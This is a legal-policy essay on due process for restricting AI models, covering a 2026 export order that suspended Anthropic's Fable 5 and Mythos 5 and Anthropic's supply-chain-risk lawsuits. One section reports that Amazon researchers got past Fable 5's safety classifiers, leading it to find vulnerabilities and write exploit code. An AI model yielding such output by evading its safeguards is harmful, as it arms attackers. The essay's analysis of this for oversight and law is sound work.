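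The most recent case, *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), limits the hearings a property owner can demand after a seizure. Alabama police seized Halima Culley's car after finding drugs while her son was driving it. The state began forfeiture proceedings within two weeks, but Culley was slow to respond and didn't get the car back for about 20 months. She argued that she was entitled to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the car while the case was pending. The Court ruled six to three that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate preliminary one. Courts consider whether the owner asked for a hearing when they judge whether it was timely, so Larch should demand one in writing on the first day.

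Police can seize a car without warning because its owner might drive it away. Because a house can't be moved, the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government seized one in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). It added that officials who claim an emergency must show that a less restrictive measure, such as a court order against selling the house, wouldn't be enough.

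The cases set no fixed deadline for the later hearing. Under *Mallen*, the acceptable delay depends on the harm it causes, the government's reason for it and the chance that the first decision was wrong. The Court accepted ninety days for a banker whom a grand jury had indicted. A developer whose product may be out of date in months, and whose suspension rests on a single test report, has a good argument for a hearing within weeks.

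### The security concern

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anyone who could reliably get past them could have used the model's full hacking ability.

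Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

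Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic controlled access. They had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

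### The order of 12 June

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Officials, however, said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays that account, along with a Politico report that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

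The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restrictions applied "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

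Foreign nationals included people living in the United States without permanent residence, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

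### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government explained itself mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Officials also said they left competitors alone because no other model had reached Mythos's level. Sacks called the order a reluctant step and denied that it was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

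Semafor reported a more alarming suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that nobody has explained what evidence supported this, and that according to Anthropic, the White House never raised it with the company. The suspicion can't count for much unless the government publishes more about it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so a government that applied this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's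 invitation, thought the government had overreacted. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that the bypass Amazon found gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't show that a better bypass would have been equally harmless. The model behind Fable's classifiers was stronger than its competitors, so officials had some reason to treat even a limited bypass more seriously than they would the same bypass in a weaker model.

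### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. Anthropic thought it had already dealt with the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation told the company that its changes weren't good enough, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then made further changes.

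On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter said he could change the list at any time and left Fable 5 under the original restrictions. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

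Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view of the old safeguards accurately, the decision to withdraw the model is hard to reconcile with it.

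Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and a large allocation of computing power for testing. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A developer in that position will probably hesitate to refuse a request from the department, even one that has little to do with security.

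### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter changes the export rules for one company without a public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. Secrecy and speed make sense when officials learn that a shipment is about to leave for a weapons programme.

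Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers on which the June letter rested. The first is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will end up with the item. A requirement covering every foreign national is hard to describe as a control on specific exports, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for it. The government can argue that the risk of diversion is worldwide, since a Chinese agent could open an account in Canada.

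The same section requires officials to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply, but under that rule officials were supposed to refuse by default.

The second power, in section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The statute sets up an interagency process, with public comment, to identify those technologies. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one. He may be right about the letters in general, but his testimony doesn't show that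 these models had ever been through the process for emerging technologies.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs on a server in Virginia and sends back text, but its weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department needed to treat that exchange as an export. It also needed to treat the same exchange with a Canadian student in Boston as a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

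Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the argument best fits the weights because they are the actual technology. But a rule about weights would have applied only to employees who handle them. It could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, without affecting the user in Toronto.

Commerce might also be able to control certain answers a model gives. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for operating a cyber weapon might qualify, and the text of those instructions would then be the export. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. To justify the letter on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would keep dangerous answers from being exported.

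Under the broadest theory, giving a user access to a model counts as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Bureau has said that merely having potential access to technology doesn't release it, and for years it told cloud companies that remote use of software wasn't an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Even the Bureau's November rule on remote access to chips formally restricts the movement of the chips rather than remote access to them.

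The government's best reply is that a competitor can distil a model by training its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access transfers something more lasting than a service. The law review responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) treats existing law as unsettled, and Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible before the letter became public. On the published text, the critics' reading is stronger for ordinary users, though a judge might be reluctant to enforce that reading during what officials call a security emergency.

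### What the export statute leaves to the courts

The export statute removes most of the protections a company has in other disputes with a federal agency. Section 4821 of Title 50 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*) exempts export functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, formal hearings, licence revocation and judicial review.

The statute makes an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a formal hearing. Anthropic was therefore entitled to more procedure before it could be fined for disobeying the order than before the order was issued.

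A developer can probably still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still bring constitutional claims, because Congress must be very clear if it means to bar them. Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional claims, so a developer could argue that an order denied it due process or restricted its speech. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption export rules of the 1990s on free speech grounds, sees the same problem in restrictions on AI models.

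Both claims have weak points. Nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, so Anthropic would have done best to rely on its existing contracts, including those with American companies whose foreign staff lost access. The speech claim depends on whether courts treat running a model for customers as expression.

A developer can also argue that officials plainly exceeded their statutory power, but this seldom succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered this argument from Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in Xinjiang that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company said export law didn't authorise listings for human rights abuses. The court held that, because ordinary review was unavailable, the company had to show an obvious violation of a clear statutory command, and that it hadn't done so. Anthropic's argument about remote access might well succeed under ordinary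 review but fail this stricter test.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A customer has a poor due process claim, because in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, since the harm to them was only indirect. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can also argue that the case is moot. Legion can answer that Commerce has kept the power to issue another such order.

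### The June order against the emergency cases

Officials had a respectable case for urgency, because a working bypass can spread online in hours and the underlying model had unusual abilities. Loveless, arguing the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a fast suspension the conservative choice, since officials can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. But Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company says nobody objected. Other models that could produce the same code also stayed on sale. The wish to strengthen government systems first is a reason for a staged release, which officials could have sought before 9 June.

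The evidence is harder to judge. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes it a more credible accuser than a competitor with nothing to lose. Amazon had also demonstrated the bypass, much as New York's laboratory had found the drug in Barchi's horse. A US official says the government ran its own tests, but it isn't clear whether it finished them before the letter went out. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much the result mattered, and a short exchange of evidence could have helped with that. Anthropic made its case by telephone, but if it never received the government's evidence, it got less process than the Supreme Court required for a school security guard in *Loudermill*.

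The order's worst substantive flaw is its breadth. Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. It also shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers while the company was trying to repair Fable. A less restrictive first step would have been to block the risky requests and send them to an older model, which is roughly how the dispute ended. Anthropic needed time to build the new classifier for this, but in the meantime it could perhaps have switched off most help with programming.

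The government might argue that Anthropic chose to withdraw both models from Americans, since the order still allowed Americans to use them. Lutnick's reported answer to Amodei makes that argument difficult. If officials wanted the models offline for everyone, they were using a law about foreign access to get a domestic result that the law doesn't provide for.

Eighteen days is quick by the standards of these cases, and far less than the 90 days in *Mallen*, but no law guaranteed that speed. The export regulations allow an appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau but set no deadline for a decision, and Kessler would have been reviewing a letter that his own superior had signed. Anthropic recovered its models through negotiation, with a staff and political contacts that a small developer wouldn't have. New York lost *Barchi*, over a 15-day suspension, because its law didn't guarantee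 a prompt hearing either. If a court found that Anthropic had a protected interest, the lack of a guaranteed hearing would be the government's weakest point.

### A defensible emergency clause

A government needs some power to stop a model quickly. Anthropic agrees with this in principle, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay published days before the order, according to Rozenshtein. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies for the government's reliance on blunt tools. A clause in a deployment law, rather than an export law, could provide both:

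1. A named senior official may restrict a model after finding in writing that it is likely to cause death, serious injury or very large damage before a hearing could take place.
2. A government laboratory must first reproduce the dangerous result and compare it with what other available models can do. If there is no time, it must do so within three days.
3. The official must use the narrowest restriction that would contain the danger, and explain why anything milder would fail.
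4. The developer receives the reasons, the unclassified evidence and a summary of any secret evidence. It has at least six hours to reply beforehand, unless the official finds that even this delay would cause serious harm.
5. The order states what the developer must do to have it lifted.
6. The order expires after 14 days. A judge may extend it once, for up to 14 more, after hearing both sides and finding that the danger continues.
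7. Ordinary judicial review applies to the order, whatever other statutes say about national security.

The 14 days come from the federal courts' rule on temporary restraining orders, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side and normally extend once for the same period. Surface mining law similarly lets inspectors halt a dangerous mine at once, but the order lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the site. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld the power to order these immediate halts.

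Under this clause, the June order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed it. The government would have had to show a judge why Fable should stay offline for the remaining four days. It might have succeeded, since its testers were still asking for changes, but it would have had to disclose more than it has so far.

The clause should require the court to rule before the fourteenth day. Otherwise, as some officials will object, the suspension could expire and put a dangerous model back on sale because a judge was busy. If the danger lasts beyond 28 days, the agency can start revocation proceedings and ask the court to keep the restriction in place until they end. By day 28 the agency will have had a month to collect evidence, so it will have no good reason to keep relying on an emergency power.

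Comparing a model with others can prevent favouritism, but it can also give developers an excuse. Anthropic has proposed that the industry score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. These criteria are sensible and would have exposed the dispute about Fable early. But the scores would protect Anthropic itself, and the first criterion has a gap. If five developers released equally dangerous models in the same month, each could point to the other four and say that its own added nothing. The official should be able to restrict all five together, with separate findings for each.

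Customers need protection too. A hospital that suddenly loses access to a model can't challenge the evidence, but the order could let existing users keep functions unrelated to the danger, or give them a few days to switch to a replacement. If Larch's model were helping people attack power stations, the official could immediately block it from working on software but let the hospital keep using it to summarize records.

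## What did courts decide in Anthropic's supply chain cases?

Anthropic's two supply chain cases concern its exclusion from government work; the company could still sell Claude, its AI model, to the public throughout. The cases matter for licensing because federal courts ruled on what procedure the government had to follow before excluding an AI developer. Both courts looked at the same few days in early 2026, but Anthropic won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

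### The contract dispute

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms let the Department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Department used the model.

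In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department, and that its other suppliers had never raised these concerns. His point was reasonable, since a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose supplier may object to a lawful use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the same argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the Department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

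On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, which told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, which quotes an early decision in the case, gives the example of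 a firm that uses Claude for its customer service chatbot and so could no longer be a defence contractor under Hegseth's order.

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than losing its own $200 million agreement. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in little more than a day. It estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year.

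The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a defence procurement law from 2010. The other was section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic learned of the designations on 4 March but didn't receive the written determination under the 2018 Act until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

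Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A company excluded under the 2018 Act can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in a trial court in California.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the February orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict. Contractors therefore still couldn't use Anthropic's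 models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

In the final ruling, Judge Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The judge found that Anthropic had a "stigma-plus" liberty interest, because the label marked it as a potential saboteur (the stigma) and the orders took away its right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as other companies (the plus). That interest was enough to support the due process claim, so the judge didn't decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its contracts.

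The government replied that the label had done no real harm, citing Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring. The judge gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the orders. The government also said that some agencies had been slow to carry out the orders, but she answered that the orders themselves determined what Anthropic had lost, regardless of how quickly agencies acted.

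The government's strongest evidence that Anthropic had received notice was the meeting of 24 February, where Hegseth told the company what to sign and exactly what he would do. But by Anthropic's undisputed account, he said nothing there about its models being insecure. The technical accusations first appeared in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the public orders. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it, and Anthropic saw it only after suing.

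The memorandum's main accusation, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, was mistaken, and a reply could have corrected it. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before the Department approves it. Michael repeated the accusation in a court declaration on 17 March, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

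That remaining worry is a serious one, because nobody can fully inspect a model of this size and a supplier might hide something in the next one. The judge accepted that national security can sometimes justify acting before giving notice, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But the Department decided when to install a new model, so it could have kept the next one out while Anthropic replied. She found no urgency that excused the lack of notice.

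The government also argued that section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. The judge replied that officials who follow a statute must still follow the Constitution. She doubted that secrecy had been the obstacle, since the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

### The statutory and speech rulings

Judge Lin also ruled that the designation violated section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. She read it as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment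 came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. The judge disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An official who expected sabotage would probably not have written that, unless he thought the right contract would remove the danger.

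A separate ruling dealt with the agencies that had obeyed the president. Section 558(b) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets an agency impose a sanction or issue an order only if the law authorises it. Several agencies said they had only been choosing software, but most had acted within hours of the president's post, and many had cited it. The judge ruled against nine agencies, including the Defense Department, the Treasury and the State Department. Five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, won because the record didn't show they had taken more than interim steps.

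Section 558(c) gives licence holders written notice and a chance to comply. This ruling doesn't extend that protection, because the judge didn't apply the provision and Anthropic had no licence for the agencies to revoke.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, but on its other claims it got nearly everything it asked for. Judge Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's order, and to permanently bar the agencies that had taken part from carrying out the measures. Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, had won its own case that month but stayed on the Department's list. Judge Lin treated Anthropic's case differently because the errors in Hesai's were only procedural, whereas Hegseth had also misapplied the law. The Department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

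### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the section 4713 exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Section 4713 normally gives a company more procedural protection than section 3252 does. The agency must tell the company about the proposed exclusion, give it 30 days to respond, and consider the response before deciding. But if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the head of the agency can decide first. The agency must then give notice and consider the company's response as soon as practicable.

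The Department used this urgent route, and the majority upheld its immediate exclusion of Anthropic (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The majority found that the Department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk covered by the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It regarded weighing the risks of a new technology as part of Hegseth's job and held that he had not violated the 2018 Act or the Constitution.

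At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Department later reconsidered the exclusion, and Anthropic received the decision by 4 June, three months after the original determination. The court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first and denied both, so the exclusion remained in effect even though Anthropic could respond to it only after it had begun.

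A later review has some value, because the Department had set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products and in June could still have changed course before that deadline. But an official who has publicly committed himself to a decision may find it hard to reverse, even if he reads the reply carefully. Hegseth had ended his post of 27 February with "This decision is final." In *Loudermill*, the Supreme Court required that the security guard have a chance to reply before dismissal as well as a fuller hearing later.

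Of the four judges who have ruled on the merits of the two designations, Lin and Henderson (in dissent) sided with Anthropic, and Katsas and Rao sided with the government.

### How far do the rulings conflict?

| Question | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures were at issue? | The section 3252 designation and the two orders of 27 February | The section 4713 exclusion |
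| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the statute require notice to the company first? | No | Yes, unless the matter is urgent |
| Did the government show a risk that the statute covers? | No | Yes |
| Could it lawfully act before hearing from Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Did it violate the Constitution? | Yes, on both speech and due process | No |
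| What happened to the measures? | The judge set them aside or blocked them | The exclusion stands |

Much of the conflict comes from the statutes. Under section 3252, the government had to show that a law about adversaries covered an American supplier with a Top Secret security clearance. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. A supplier that openly trains a model to refuse certain lawful tasks arguably manipulates the model's operation. Anthropic can answer that "otherwise manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only similar conduct. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to different threats.

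The measures also differed in scope. Judge Lin reviewed bans that covered every federal agency and contractors' private business. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a measure limited to the Department's own supply chain, where officials have the strongest claim to choose whom they trust. Its ruling therefore doesn't contradict Judge Lin's decision on the wider bans.

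The courts also had different evidence. On the constitutional claims, Judge Lin could consider Anthropic's technical declarations, which the government didn't rebut. A court reviewing an exclusion under the 2018 Act works mainly from the agency's record. By September, the D.C. Circuit also had the Department's reconsideration before it.

The courts also disagreed about speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes the dispute before the D.C. Circuit as being about contract terms rather than what Anthropic had said. Judge Lin thought the public criticism had turned an ordinary contract dispute into a punishment. The government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it generally may not punish the company for complaining in public.

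The two courts disagree less about due process than their results suggest. Judge Lin accepted that officials can postpone notice when the urgency is genuine, and she took much of her reasoning from the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions, including *Hesai*. A panel of the D.C. Circuit can't overrule those decisions. Both courts therefore allow officials to act before giving notice when waiting would be dangerous, but they disagree about how convincingly the Department had to show that danger.

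Judge Lin has the better argument on urgency. If the Department had given notice on 3 March, Anthropic's 30 days to reply would have ended on 2 April, while the 180 days for removing its products ran until about the start of September. Removing a model from working systems takes time, so a long phase-out doesn't prove there was no urgency. The Department may also have wanted to stop contractors from building Claude into new systems during a conflict, and it told Judge Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers didn't deal well enough with subcontractors. But a 30-day freeze on new uses would have addressed that concern while Anthropic replied.

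### Appeals and rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the petition makes four arguments, including that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

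The case was still open in November. Morse, writing on 20 November, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what conduct could get them excluded. CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern also applies to companies with no stake in the dispute.

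In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then had that appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from the August ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which wouldn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

For now, the two rulings can both be in effect. The Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work under section 4713. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with companies that also serve the military.

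### What the rulings mean for a licensing law

Neither court considered a licence to deploy, so neither ruling settles what notice a developer should get before losing one. Judge Lin's reasoning would most help a developer that never needed a licence and has to rely on a stigma-plus claim. Other courts could consider her reasoning but wouldn't have to follow it.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that if a licensing law lets officials skip notice for "urgent" reasons without defining the word, a court may largely accept their judgement. The law should therefore require officials to make a specific finding about the harm that waiting for a reply would cause.

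Officials should also have to tell the developer what they are actually accusing it of. The demand that Anthropic accept new terms contained no technical claim for the company to answer. If the Department had said on 24 February that it feared Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, the company's engineers could have responded before the deadline three days later.

Anthropic defeated one designation but remained excluded under another, and the export order of June 2026 relied on yet another set of powers. If Congress gave Larch a right to a hearing before revocation but left those powers unchanged, officials could avoid the hearing by using one of them instead. A licensing law should therefore specify whether its procedure also applies when an agency uses another law to take the same model off the market.

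## Can a law declare deployment rights forfeited without a hearing?

Legislators could also avoid a hearing by writing its result into the statute. The following clause is hypothetical:

> If a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations without first registering the run, the law conclusively presumes that the model is unsafe, and the developer forfeits the right to deploy it.

The clause contains an irrebuttable presumption, a rule that treats one fact (no registration) as proof of another (danger) and allows no evidence to the contrary. If Larch's form arrived the day after training started, Larch would lose the right to release the model even if three laboratories later found it safe.

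No AI statute or published draft appears to make a developer forfeit deployment rights automatically, without a hearing. New York comes closest by forbidding a large developer to run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but a developer that files late can still run its model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar a developer from deploying only while it stayed out of the federal testing programme. Congress has used automatic forfeiture for mining claims, though, and it could appeal to an AI regulator with too few staff to look for unregistered runs.

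### Presumptions the Supreme Court struck down

In the early 1970s the Supreme Court rejected a series of laws that drew a conclusion about a person from a single fact and did not let the person rebut it. One of the first cases was *Bell v. Burson*, in which Georgia had suspended an uninsured clergyman's driving licence without considering whether he was at fault for an accident.

In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the state took Peter Stanley's three children after their mother died, because Illinois law treated all unmarried fathers as unfit. Stanley had lived with her on and off for 18 years but never married her. Other parents could have a hearing on their fitness before losing their children. The Court accepted that most unmarried fathers might be neglectful, but said that some were not. It held that the state could not refuse Stanley a hearing just because it was easier to presume he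 was unfit than to prove it.

The U.S. Supreme Court stated the doctrine most fully in *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973). Margaret Kline applied to the University of Connecticut from California, then married a lifelong Connecticut resident and moved there. She had a home and a driving licence in the state and was registered to vote there. Connecticut still charged her $800 more than a resident in her first year, because its law fixed a married student's status by her address on the day she applied, for as long as she remained a student. The Court held that a state that claims to base tuition on residence can't use a permanent presumption of non-residence if the presumption is "not necessarily or universally true in fact" and the state has another reasonable way to determine residence. Connecticut had one, since it had begun checking voter registration, tax returns and similar evidence after a lower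 court ruled against it.

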